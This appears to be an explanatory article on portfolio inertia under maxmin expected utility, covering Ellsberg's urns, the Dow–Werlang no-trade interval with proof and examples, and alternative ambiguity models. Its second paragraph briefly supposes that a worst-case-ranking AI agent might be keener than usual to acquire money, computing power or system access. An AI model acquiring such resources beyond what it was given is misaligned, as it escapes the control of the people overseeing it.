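# Portfolio inertia and no-trade intervals under maxmin expected utility

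## Risk, ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Portfolio inertia is the behaviour of an investor who keeps the same position in an asset while its price moves through a whole range. One explanation for it is a theorem about people who lack a single trusted probability estimate. An investor who takes several estimates seriously, and judges each option by the estimate under which it does worst, will neither buy an asset nor sell it short at any price between two limits. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, published the result. (To sell an asset short is to borrow it and sell it now, with an obligation to buy it back and return it later, so that the seller gains if the price falls.)

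The theorem's reasoning would also apply to an AI agent that ranked its options by their worst case. Some of the trades open to it would be ways of obtaining money, computing power or access to systems. Such an agent might be reluctant to acquire resources, or, from some starting positions, it might be keener to acquire them than an agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility. The outcome depends on details of the theory, which grew out of a puzzle about betting on coloured balls.

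### Known and unknown odds

Economists usually model choice under uncertainty with expected utility. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a number, called its utility, to each outcome. She then picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities. A probability distribution over the states is called a prior. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if she had exactly one prior, even if nobody has told her the odds.

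Savage's theorem does not determine which prior she should have. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. Five online calculators, working from the same medical data, estimate it at 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 per cent. John could adopt one of these figures, or average them, but he would have no good reason for the choice. Gilboa and Marinacci think it more rational for him to admit that he does not know.

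A roulette player faces risk, which is uncertainty with known probabilities, whereas John faces ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown. Many economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who drew a similar line in 1921. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) points out that Knight believed people form probability estimates even where no objective odds exist, and act on them as they would on any others, so the label is a little unfair to him.

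### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described a case in which people seem not to bet according to a single set of probabilities. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A player bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random and wins $100 if correct. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. Yet they preferred a bet on red from Urn II to a bet on red from Urn I, and they had the same preference for Urn II when betting on black.

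No single prior fits these choices. Let p be the probability of drawing red from Urn I:

- preferring red from Urn II requires 1/2 > p;
- preferring black from Urn II requires 1/2 > 1 − p, which means p > 1/2.

The player's attitude to money cannot rescue the prior, because all the bets have the same two outcomes, $100 and nothing.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, and a minority of people answered differently. He was struck by how many people, including Savage himself, held to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. Letting people first draw a small sample from Urn I, say one red ball and one black, also made little difference. Laboratory experiments have since reproduced the pattern many times, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites some that found it rarer than economists tend to assume. Hill (2018)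 notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten colours instead of two. The urns are therefore weak evidence for a universal human trait, but much better evidence that a reflective person can choose in an orderly way without a single prior.

### Scoring a bet by its worst prior

It is tempting to say that Ellsberg's players simply feared the worst outcome. That cannot be right, since the worst outcome of every bet is $0, and a player who looked only at worst outcomes would have been indifferent among all of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that the player looks for the worst prior instead. She has too little information to settle on one distribution, so she keeps a whole set of priors C, and she scores an option f by its lowest expected utility over that set:

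V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here u is her utility function and E_P is the expectation under the prior P. She picks the option with the highest V, which is why the rule is called maxmin expected utility.

Suppose that she considers every value of p from 0.3 to 0.7 possible, and set u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0. A bet on red from Urn I has expected utility p, which is lowest at p = 0.3, so V = 0.3. A bet on black from Urn I has expected utility 1 − p, which is lowest at p = 0.7, so V = 0.3 as well. Either bet on Urn II has V = 0.5. These are the preferences that Ellsberg reported. She would still prefer either bet on Urn II to either bet on Urn I under any range of p that extends to both sides of one half.

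The worst prior depended on the bet. It was one with few red balls when the player bet on red, and one with many when she bet on black. No single pessimistic prior about the urn's contents could therefore represent her caution. The no-trade interval also arises because the worst prior depends on the position taken.

If the set of priors reflected only the stated facts, p would range from 0 to 1 and a bet on Urn I would be worth nothing, less than a bet on drawing the one winning ball out of a hundred. Hill discusses this objection and answers that the set need not match the available information, since an agent may have reason to use a narrower one or may simply be bold enough to do so. In Ellsberg's own proposal, the decision-maker forms a best estimate, places some degree of confidence in it, and gives the remaining weight to the worst of the distributions that still seem reasonable. Machina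 and Siniscalchi show that this is maxmin expected utility with a suitably shrunken set. With a best estimate of one half, confidence of 0.6, and every composition of the urn still considered reasonable, the shrunken set is the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the set of priors reflects both an agent's beliefs and her attitude to ambiguity. If two agents have the same utility function, one is more averse to ambiguity than the other exactly when her set of priors contains the other's. An observer who sees a wide set cannot tell whether the agent has little information or strongly dislikes ambiguity.

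### The two axioms behind the rule

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published their theorem identifying the pattern of choices that amounts to using the maxmin rule. The options are acts, which assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. In an even mixture of acts f and g, a fair coin toss after the state is settled determines which act pays.

Expected utility rests on the independence axiom, which says that an agent who prefers f to g must still prefer f to g after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act h. Ellsberg's players violate this axiom. They are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Urn I. If each bet is mixed evenly with the bet on black, the first becomes an even mixture of red and black, and the second is still the bet on black. Independence therefore requires the players to be indifferent between the mixture and the bet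 on black. But the mixture wins with probability one half whichever ball is drawn, so it is as good as a bet on Urn II, which the players strictly prefer to a bet on Urn I.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with two weaker conditions.

Certainty-independence keeps the independence requirement only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act cannot offset another act's variation across states, so mixing it into two acts in the same proportion should not change their ranking. Gilboa and Marinacci compare this mixing to a change in the unit of measurement.

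Uncertainty aversion concerns mixtures of acts that offset one another. If an agent is indifferent between f and g, she must like any mixture of the two at least as much as either. In the example above, each bet on Urn I scores 0.3 and their even mixture scores 0.5. The gain comes from hedging, since one bet pays when the other loses.

The remaining axioms are conventional. The agent can rank all acts consistently, her preferences have no sudden jumps, she never ranks one act below another if the first is at least as good in every state, and she is not indifferent among all acts. An agent satisfies all the axioms if and only if some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors represent her choices by the maxmin rule, and her choices then determine the set uniquely. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) If hedging never makes her better off, the set contains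 a single prior and she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

### Lower and upper expectations

For an asset with an uncertain payoff X, the lower expectation is the smallest value of E_P[X] over the set of priors, and the upper expectation is the largest. For example, suppose an asset pays $100 if a ball drawn from Urn I is red and nothing otherwise. If the probability p of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the priors, the asset's lower expectation is $30 and its upper expectation is $70.

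A buyer who cares only about expected dollars values this asset at $30. A short seller must pay $100 if the ball is red, so her worst prior is p = 0.7, which gives an expected payment of $70. In symbols, min E_P[−X] = −max E_P[X]. The value of a position is proportional to its size on each side of zero, but the slope changes at zero because buying and shorting have different worst priors. An investor who starts with nothing at stake therefore neither buys nor shorts at prices between $30 and $70, which form the no-trade interval.

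### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Dow and Werlang used a formalism that David Schmeidler (1989) had developed in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, rather than sets of priors. Schmeidler started with two coins, one thoroughly tested and found fair, the other unknown. Most people would put the probability of heads at one half for both, but with less confidence for the unknown coin. Schmeidler wanted a measure of belief that could reflect this difference in confidence.

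His measure is a capacity, a function ν that gives each event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than any event it includes. A capacity need not be additive. For Urn I, ν(red) and ν(black) may both be 0.3, while ν(red or black) = 1. The missing 0.4 is weight that the agent does not know how to allocate.

Averaging with such numbers takes some care. Machina and Siniscalchi show what goes wrong if one just multiplies each payoff by its capacity and adds. With three states of capacity one half each, payoffs of 7, 8 and 9 would come to 12, more than a sure payoff of 10 that beats them in every state. The Choquet integral avoids this by ranking the payoffs first. Order them from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, and let Aᵢ be the event that one of the i best states occurs. Then

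∫ f dν = x₁ν(A₁) + x₂[ν(A₂) − ν(A₁)] + … + xₙ[1 − ν(Aₙ₋₁)]

The weight on each payoff is the increase in capacity from adding its state to the set of states with better payoffs, and the weights sum to one. If red has capacity 0.3, a position that pays 100 on red and 20 on black has the value 100 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 44.

The maxmin rule also gives 44. Under a prior p the position is worth 20 + 80p, which is lowest at p = 0.3. The core of a capacity is the set of all priors that give every event at least as much probability as the capacity does. In this example, it is the range of p from 0.3 to 0.7. A capacity is convex if ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) for all events A and B. Schmeidler proved that the Choquet integral for a convex capacity equals the lowest expectation over the core, which is why the two values agree here.

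The Choquet sum can be written in layers, as the worst payoff xₙ for certain, plus (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ)ν(Aₙ₋₁), and so on up to (x₁ − x₂)ν(A₁). Every prior in the core gives each Aᵢ a probability of at least ν(Aᵢ), so its expected payoff is at least the Choquet value. The weights in the original sum form a prior whose expected payoff equals the Choquet value, and this prior is in the core because ν is convex.

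In Schmeidler's theory, an agent satisfies the uncertainty aversion axiom exactly when her capacity is convex. Dow and Werlang's uncertainty-averse investor is therefore a maxmin investor whose set of priors is the core of her capacity. The converse fails, because some sets of priors are not the core of any capacity. Gilboa and Marinacci give an example with three states in which the agent knows only that the second is at least twice as likely as the third. Bounds on the probabilities of events cannot express that knowledge. The tightest such bounds require only that the third state have probability at most one third, so they allow a prior that assigns zero to the second state and one third to the third.

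### Two kinds of caution

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in outcomes when the odds are known, and in this theory it comes from the curvature of the utility function. Ambiguity aversion, which many of these authors call uncertainty aversion, is a dislike of not knowing the odds, and it comes from having more than one prior. An agent can have either without the other. If utility is simply dollars and p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the bet on Urn II is worth a sure $50 and the bet on Urn I a sure $30. If utility is the square root of dollars, the same bets are worth $25 and $9. Curvature lowers the value of both bets, but they differ in value only because the agent has more than one prior.

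The separation is less clear outside such examples. Epstein (1999) modelled his definition of uncertainty aversion on that of risk aversion, with unambiguous events in place of sure payments, but his definition requires specifying beforehand which events are unambiguous. Machina and Siniscalchi report that economists have not agreed on exactly what ambiguity aversion is.

The distinction between risk and ambiguity affects the prices at which an investor trades. In the working paper *Uncertainty Aversion and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1988) describe an uncertainty-averse investor who neither buys nor shorts an asset over a range of prices, whereas an investor who maximizes expected utility takes no position at exactly one price. The range widens as the investor's aversion to uncertainty grows.

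## The no-trade interval: statement, proof and example

### One switch price under expected utility

Suppose an expected-utility investor, whose wealth W is certain and who has one prior P, can buy or short any quantity of a single uncertain asset with payoff X at a price p. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1965 that, however much she dislikes risk, she buys some of the asset whenever p is below its expected payoff E_P[X] and shorts some whenever p is above it. She stays out only when p equals E_P[X], which Mukerji and Tallon call the switch price in *Ellsberg’s 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*.

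She trades despite her risk aversion because a small position adds little risk relative to its expected profit. If she holds θ units, her expected profit is θ(E_P[X] − p), while the utility she loses from risk is roughly proportional to θ². A small enough position is therefore always worth taking. For example, suppose the asset pays 1 or 3 with equal odds, and she has wealth 10 and logarithmic utility. The expected payoff is 2. She buys about half a unit at a price of 1.95 and shorts about half a unit at 2.05. *Market Allocations under Ambiguity* (Billot, Mukerji and Tallon, 2019) describes such an investor as locally risk neutral.

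Arrow's result makes inertia hard to explain. Asano (2004), in *Portfolio Inertia under Ambiguity*, observes that some stocks go untraded for minutes or longer, and argues that institutional investors' transaction costs are too small to explain this. Pauses in trading can have other causes, but in theory the no-trade interval has zero width when there is one prior and no trading costs.

### The theorem

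Dow and Werlang kept Arrow's problem and replaced the single prior with a convex capacity ν. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, restate the theorem with its assumptions:

- The investor has certain wealth W > 0 and holds none of the asset.
- The asset has a price p > 0 and a bounded payoff X, both in today's money.
- Her utility function u is increasing and concave, and has two continuous derivatives.
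- She ranks positions by the Choquet integral of utility with respect to ν.

I(X) denotes the Choquet integral of the payoff X. A risk-averse investor buys the asset if p < I(X), shorts it if p > −I(−X), and takes no position at prices between the two. A risk-neutral investor does the same, except that she is also willing to trade at the two end prices.

Since ν is convex, I(X) and −I(−X) are the lower and upper expectations of X over the core of ν. The proof below uses sets of priors directly, so it also covers sets that are not the core of any capacity.

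### The slopes on either side of zero

Let θ be the number of units she holds, with negative numbers for short positions. By the maxmin rule, the score of a position is

V(θ) = min over P in C of E_P[u(W + θ(X − p))]

and the score of staying out is V(0) = u(W).

Start with a small purchase. Because X is bounded, her wealth changes only slightly in every state, and her utility is close to u(W) + θu′(W)(X − p). The only part of this expression that varies across states is X. Since θ is positive, the worst prior is the one with the lowest expected payoff, and

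V(θ) ≈ u(W) + θu′(W)(lower expectation − p).

The slope of V just to the right of zero is therefore u′(W)(lower expectation − p).

For a small short position, θ is negative and high payoffs hurt her. The worst prior is now the one with the highest expected payoff, which gives

V(θ) ≈ u(W) + θu′(W)(upper expectation − p).

The slope of V just to the left of zero is u′(W)(upper expectation − p).

Because u′(W) is positive, the price alone decides the sign of each slope:

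- If p is below the lower expectation, V rises to the right of zero, so some purchase beats staying out.
- If p is above the upper expectation, V rises to the left of zero, so some short position beats staying out.
- If p lies between the two expectations, V falls in both directions, so staying out beats every small position.

We still have to rule out large positions at prices inside the interval. Under any single prior, expected utility is concave in θ because u is concave. The minimum of concave functions is also concave, and a concave function that falls on both sides of zero cannot rise again further away. Zero is therefore the best position. At an endpoint of the interval, one of the slopes is zero, but concavity still ensures that no position is better than not trading.

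With a single prior the two slopes are equal, and V has its peak at zero for exactly one price. With several priors the slope drops at zero by u′(W) times the gap between the upper and lower expectations. This drop is the kink, and the peak of V stays at the kink while the price moves through the interval. Billot and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of the extra return that an investor demands. The premium for risk, per unit held, vanishes as the position shrinks, but the premium for ambiguity does not. (Some theories of choice with known odds also produce a kink at zero, so a kink alone does not prove that ambiguity is at work.)

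The proof relies on W being certain. If the investor already held an asset whose payoff varied with the same states, that holding could determine the worst prior for both small purchases and small sales, and the kink at zero could disappear. However, in *Subadditive Probabilities and Portfolio Inertia*, Simonsen and Werlang (1991) also obtained inertia for an investor with positive holdings of every asset.

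### An asset that pays 1 or 3

*Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets* (Mukerji and Tallon, 2001) illustrates the theorem with an asset that pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H. The investor's utility is linear, and her capacity gives 0.3 to L and 0.4 to H. Her priors are therefore all those with P(H) between 0.4 and 0.7.

A buyer's worst prior has P(H) = 0.4, so one unit is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 to her. A short seller's worst prior has P(H) = 0.7, so she expects to pay 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. The no-trade interval runs from 1.8 to 2.4.

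| Price | Worst expected profit from buying one unit | Worst expected profit from shorting one unit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.7 | Buy |
| 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | No position |
| 2.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | No position |
| 2.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 | Short |

An expected-utility investor with P(H) = 0.55 would switch from buying to shorting at a price of 2.1. She would buy at 2.0 and short at 2.3, but the maxmin investor would not trade at either price.

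If P(H) ranges only from 0.5 to 0.6, the lower expectation is 2.0 and the upper expectation is 2.2. At a price of 2.3 the maxmin investor now shorts the asset too, because her expected profit is 0.1 even under her worst prior. For this asset, the no-trade interval is twice as wide as the range of P(H), since the two payoffs differ by 2.

The general relation between the capacity and the width of the interval uses a quantity that Dow and Werlang introduced. As Asano reports, they measured uncertainty aversion about an event A by 1 − ν(A) − ν(not A), the weight that the investor gives neither to the event nor to its complement. A step in Chateauneuf and Ventura's proof shows how these weights add up:

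width of the interval = ∫ [1 − ν(X ≥ t) − ν(X < t)] dt

The integrand at each threshold t is Dow and Werlang's measure for the event that the payoff reaches t. In the example, it is 0.3 for thresholds between 1 and 3 and zero elsewhere, so the interval's width is 0.6. If one investor has a larger measure than another for every event, the first investor's interval for any asset is at least as wide as the second's.

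Dow and Werlang's measure of uncertainty aversion does not determine where the interval lies. An investor with ν(L) = 0.6 and ν(H) = 0.05 has an interval from 1.1 to 1.8. It is slightly wider than the one in the example but covers entirely different prices, because she thinks H is less likely. At a price of 2.0 she shorts the asset. An investor who is more uncertainty-averse by this measure can therefore trade at a price where a less averse investor does not.

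### Seeing the price first

The theorem also assumes that the investor knows the price when she chooses. Billot and colleagues discuss a result by Greinecker and Kuzmics (2019) about limit orders, which commit an investor in advance to a trade at each possible price. If investors must use such orders, those who are ambiguity-averse behave no differently from expected utility maximisers.

The asset that pays 1 or 3 can show why, with P(H) again between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose that its price will be 1.9 or 2.3 with equal odds, whatever the asset goes on to pay. Consider an order to buy one unit at 1.9 and short one unit at 2.3. Averaged over the two prices, its profit is

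½(X − 1.9) + ½(2.3 − X) = 0.2.

The payoff X cancels, so the order has an expected profit of 0.2 under every prior, and the investor prefers it to staying out. Before the price is known, the possible purchase and the possible short sale hedge each other. If she waits until she sees the price, only one of them is available, and either one alone has a worst-case expected profit of −0.1, so she does nothing.

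### Risk aversion and the size of the trade

The curvature of u affects how much she trades outside the interval but not its endpoints, because both slopes at zero contain the same positive factor u′(W), which cannot change their signs.

In the earlier example, the no-trade interval runs from 1.8 to 2.4. At a price of 1.7, an investor with wealth of 10 buys about 1.1 units if her utility is the logarithm of wealth. If it is −1/wealth, which makes her more averse to risk, she buys about 0.54 units. A risk-neutral investor buys as much as she can afford. At a price of 1.9, all three hold none of the asset.

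Kozhan, in *Multiple Priors and No-Transaction Region*, derives an explicit formula for one case. The investor divides her initial wealth W₀ between a safe asset, which returns 1 + r for every dollar invested, and a stock. The stock's return is normally distributed with a given variance σ², but its mean could be anything from μ_min to μ_max. Her utility is 1 − e^(−γx), where a higher γ means greater risk aversion. The best share of wealth to put into the stock is

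- (μ_min − (1 + r)) / (γW₀σ²) if μ_min is above 1 + r;
- (μ_max − (1 + r)) / (γW₀σ²), a short position, if μ_max is below 1 + r;
- zero otherwise.

Doubling γ or the variance halves the position without changing which case applies. She invests less in a more volatile stock, but volatility does not make her stay out, because the condition for staying out involves only the range of possible means.

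Because of this separation, an observer could in principle infer her lower and upper expectations from the prices at which she starts to buy and to short. The size of her trades would then provide evidence about her risk aversion.

### Buying and selling prices in the theory of probability

Statisticians had questioned the single switch price long before Dow and Werlang's paper. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, took a person's degree of belief to be the price at which she would trade a bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he assumed in effect that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Cedric Smith challenged this assumption in 1961. He proposed to test the strength of a person's beliefs by the odds at which she would bet, and concluded that personal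 probabilities lie within intervals rather than having precise values.

Peter Walley developed the idea into a general theory in a 1991 book. His "lower prevision" of a gamble is the highest price a person will pay for it, and his "upper prevision" is the lowest price at which she will sell it. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) summarizes the case for two prices. A single fair price presupposes that, whatever her beliefs, she will either buy or sell at almost any price, but someone who knows very little about the gamble may not be willing to do either.

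Selling X for an amount t is the same transaction as buying −X for −t. The upper prevision of X is therefore minus the lower prevision of −X, just as with upper and lower expectations. Walley also required a person's prices to be coherent, meaning that no combination of trades she accepts implies a higher buying price than the one she has stated. If she would pay up to 40 for one gamble and up to 40 for another, she must be willing to pay at least 80 for the pair.

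By the lower envelope theorem, which *Convex Imprecise Previsions* restates, buying prices are coherent exactly when there is a set of priors such that each gamble's buying price is its minimum expected value over that set. A person with coherent prices therefore has the same buying and selling prices for a gamble as a risk-neutral maxmin investor with that set of priors.

The two theories differ in what they imply between those prices. Walley's theory describes which trades a person is prepared to make, and at prices in the gap she has not committed herself to any. Dow and Werlang's investor ranks every position, and at those prices she strictly prefers to hold nothing. Their theorem also allows for risk aversion and lets her choose the quantity, so the gap in her prices predicts her portfolio.

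### Inertia without convexity

Asano showed that inertia does not require the convex capacity that Dow and Werlang assumed. Asano's investor is considering the shares of a company that does business in Japan and the United States. She is willing to assign a probability to each economy doing well, say 0.5 for Japan and 0.6 for the United States, but not to both doing well, because she does not know how the two economies are related.

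Her capacity gives each event the probability of the most likely event within it that she can assess. "At least one economy does well" gets 0.6, the probability that the United States does well, and "both do well" gets 0. This capacity is not convex, because the capacities for each economy doing well add up to 0.5 + 0.6, which is more than the 0.6 + 0 for "at least one" and "both". But it is super-additive, meaning that if two events cannot both happen, the capacity of "one or the other" is at least the sum of their capacities.

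Suppose a share pays 4 if both economies do well, 3 if only the American one does, 2 if only the Japanese one does, and 1 if neither does. Under the Choquet integral, buying the share is worth 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.2 to her. The same calculation for a short position gives 3.1, so she does not trade at prices between 2.2 and 3.1.

Asano's proof uses a version of Jensen's inequality for capacities instead of a worst prior, because the Choquet integral for a capacity that is not convex need not be the minimum of any set of expectations. By this inequality, if u is increasing and concave, the Choquet integral of u(Y) is at most u(I(Y)) for any payoff Y. When the price is above I(X), the Choquet value of the investor's wealth after a purchase is below W, so by the inequality the purchase is worth less than u(W). A similar argument rules out short positions when the price is below −I(−X).

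Asano's example shows that the Choquet model can produce inertia without convexity, but it does not give a maxmin investor any reason for inertia. With the payoffs above, a share pays 1, plus 2 if the American economy does well, plus 1 if the Japanese one does. Its expected payoff is 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.7, no matter how the two economies are related, so a maxmin investor who considered every possible relation between them would have a single switch price of 2.7. Asano's investor hesitates because she does not know how they are related, even though this does not affect the expected payoff.

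Asano also proved that the interval never widens, and may narrow, when the investor can assign probabilities to more events. If she learned the probability that both economies do well, she could work out the probability of every combination, and her interval would shrink to the single price of 2.7.

### The exact condition

Chateauneuf and Ventura identified the weakest condition under which a Choquet investor has a no-trade interval. They assumed that her utility function is increasing with a continuous derivative, and that at least one event has a capacity strictly between 0 and 1. They then proved that two statements are equivalent:

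- For every asset, I(X) is at most −I(−X), and she buys at prices below I(X), shorts at prices above −I(−X), and takes no position from one price to the other.
- Every event satisfies ν(A) + ν(not A) ≤ 1, and u is concave.

To see why the inequality is necessary, take an asset that pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. The investor's buying price is ν(A) and her selling price is 1 − ν(not A). If ν(A) and ν(not A) were both 0.6, she would pay up to 0.6 for the asset and would short it at any price above 0.4, so at 0.5 she would rather buy or short the asset than not trade. Concavity is necessary because an investor who enjoyed risk would buy some assets at prices slightly above I(X).

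This condition is weaker than super-additivity and much weaker than convexity. Suppose there are three states, each with capacity 0.4, and every pair of states has capacity 0.5. The capacities of each state and its complement then sum to 0.9, so the investor has a no-trade interval for every asset whose payoff varies. Yet the capacity is not super-additive, because each pair has capacity 0.5 while its two states' capacities sum to 0.8. The core is also empty, because no prior gives all three states a probability of at least 0.4. Her inertia therefore cannot come from judging each position by its worst prior in the core.

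The condition permits equality, so it also covers Arrow's investor, whose interval is a single point. An asset's interval has positive width only if the sum is below 1 for some event on which its payoff depends. For a maxmin investor, the interval has positive width exactly when the asset's expected payoff differs across her priors.

### Attraction to perfect hedging

Chateauneuf and Ventura also express the condition in terms of choices between assets. A perfect hedge is a combination of two assets that pays the same amount in every state. An investor is attracted to perfect hedging if she likes that sure amount at least as much as whichever of the two assets she likes less.

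For example, half a unit of the asset that pays 1 in L and 3 in H, combined with half a unit of one that pays 3 in L and 1 in H, pays 2 for certain. If P(H) ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, a risk-neutral maxmin investor values the first asset at 1.8 and the second at 1.6, so she prefers the sure 2 to either of them. The investor who gave capacity 0.6 to both A and its complement instead prefers either bet to an equal mix of the two. She values a bet of 1 on A and a bet of 1 against A at 0.6 each, but half of each pays only 0.5 for certain.

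This is a milder requirement than Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom, because it concerns only mixtures that remove the uncertainty altogether.

Two assets are comonotone if their payoffs never move in opposite directions from one state to another, so neither can hedge the other. In the Choquet model, u is concave exactly when an investor who is indifferent between two comonotone assets likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. Chateauneuf and Ventura proved that an investor has the no-trade interval if and only if she has this preference for diversification and is also attracted to perfect hedging.

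### Assets with negative payoffs

Dow and Werlang assumed that wealth and the price are positive, so the investor can always afford a small purchase. Chateauneuf and Ventura dropped this assumption and excluded only trades for which she would have to borrow. Their result therefore applies to an insurer, who takes on a customer's possible loss. In the theorem's terms, the insurer buys an asset with a negative payoff, and its price is negative because the customer pays her to take it.

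She agrees only if the premium exceeds −I(X), which is the highest expected loss over her priors when the capacity is convex. Suppose the loss would be 100 and its probability lies between 2 and 5 per cent. She requires a premium above 5, and if she is risk averse she may cover only part of the loss. She would take the other side, paying a premium to receive 100 if the loss occurs, only if that premium were below 2. At premiums between 2 and 5 she does neither, whereas an expected-utility insurer who put the probability at 3 per cent would offer at least some cover at any premium above 3.

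## Which preferences produce the interval and which do not

The no-trade interval comes from a kink at zero in the value of a position. Aversion to ambiguity can create such a kink, but so can certain attitudes to known odds, and some ambiguity-averse preferences produce no kink. This section compares preferences by keeping the assumptions of Dow and Werlang's theorem and changing only how the investor values a position of θ units.

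### Kinks when the odds are known

Arrow's investor has a single switch price because her risk premium, the amount she would pay to avoid a gamble, shrinks much faster than the stakes. In *First order versus second order risk aversion* (1990), Segal and Spivak contrasted this case with first-order risk aversion, where the premium for a small gamble is proportional to the stakes. They proved in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (1996) that first-order risk aversion is equivalent to a kind of non-differentiability in the preferences.

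Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, has this property. The investor knows the odds but gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. If a gamble pays x₁ with probability q and a larger amount x₂ otherwise, its value is

V = g(q)u(x₁) + [1 − g(q)]u(x₂), with g(q) > q.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether an asset pays 1 or 3, and g(1/2) = 0.6. If an investor buys the asset, her worse outcome is the payoff of 1, so she buys only at prices below 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If she shorts it, her worse outcome is the payoff of 3, so she shorts only at prices above 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The slope jumps at a zero position because the extra weight moves from one payoff to the other. Although she knows the odds, she trades this asset exactly as a maxmin investor would if his priors put the probability of the high payoff between 0.4 and 0.6.

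In *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle*, Epstein and Zin (1990) calculated the premium for a small two-outcome gamble as kσ, where σ is the gamble's standard deviation and k = [g(q) − q]/√(q(1 − q)). In the coin example, σ = 1 and k = 0.2, so a buyer values each unit at 0.2 less than its expected payoff of 2, however few units she buys. For an expected-utility investor with wealth 10 and logarithmic utility, the discount per unit is about 0.05 if she buys one unit and 0.005 if she buys a tenth of a unit.

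Epstein and Zin add that Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion also implies first-order risk aversion. In that theory, outcomes worse than the gamble's own value count for extra:

V = E[u] − βE[max(V − u, 0)]

With β = 0.5 and even odds, the worse outcome again gets a weight of 0.6, and the interval again runs from 1.8 to 2.2. The slope jumps because the outcome that disappoints a buyer pleases a short seller.

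An expected-utility investor can also have a kink if her utility function has one at her current wealth. But an increasing, concave function has at most countably many kinks, so almost any change in her wealth would remove the interval, whereas a rank-dependent investor has a kink at every level of wealth.

Dow and Werlang's formula can fit an investor's choices even when she faces no ambiguity. The coin-toss investor's choices fit a Choquet integral with ν(high) = ν(low) = 0.4, so Dow and Werlang's measure of uncertainty aversion is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, although she knows the odds. Mukerji and Tallon cite a more general result by Peter Wakker, that rank-dependent investors are exactly those Choquet investors who act on a single probability distribution.

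### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A smooth model of decision making under ambiguity*, proposed a theory that accommodates Ellsberg's choices without a kink. The investor has a set of priors and a distribution μ, which states how likely she thinks each prior is to be the right one. She works out her expected utility under each prior, applies an increasing function φ to the result, and averages over μ:

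V(θ) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(W + θ(X − p))])]

If φ is concave, the investor dislikes positions whose expected utility depends on which prior is right. If φ is linear, she maximizes expected utility under the average prior P̄.

The slope of the smooth investor's objective at θ = 0 is φ′(u(W))u′(W)(E_P̄[X] − p) on both sides, so she switches between buying and selling at a single price, her expected payoff under the average prior. Near zero, each prior's expected utility is close to a straight line in θ, and all these lines cross at θ = 0. Averaging them gives another straight line, whereas a maxmin investor uses the lowest of them at each θ, which produces a kink where they cross.

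Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, compare the two theories on an asset that will be worth −1 or 1. A risk-neutral investor can buy or short up to one unit, and she thinks the probability of the higher value is either 1/4 or 3/4. Under maxmin she takes no position at prices between −1/2 and 1/2. Under the smooth model, with equal weight on the two priors and an exponential φ whose ambiguity aversion is a, her position at those prices is

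θ = (1/a) ln[(1/2 − p)/(1/2 + p)], up to the limit of one unit.

| Price | Expected utility, even odds | Smooth, a = 1 | Smooth, a = 10 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any position | None | None | None |
| 0.1 | Short 1 | Short 0.41 | Short 0.04 | None |
| 0.3 | Short 1 | Short 1 | Short 0.14 | None |
| 0.6 | Short 1 | Short 1 | Short 1 | Short 1 |

Ambiguity aversion shrinks the smooth investor's position, but the position is zero only at a price of 0. Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, explain why a maxmin investor differs when both investors are risk neutral. More ambiguity about an asset's expected payoff affects the smooth investor like an increase in risk, which hardly matters for small positions. It can affect the maxmin investor like a fall in the expected payoff, which matters for positions of any size.

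As ambiguity aversion a grows, the smooth investor's positions inside the interval shrink towards zero, and maxmin is the limit as a goes to infinity. In practice, smooth and maxmin investors can be hard to tell apart. If the asset traded only in hundredths of a unit, a smooth investor with a = 100 would not trade at any price between about −0.12 and 0.12.

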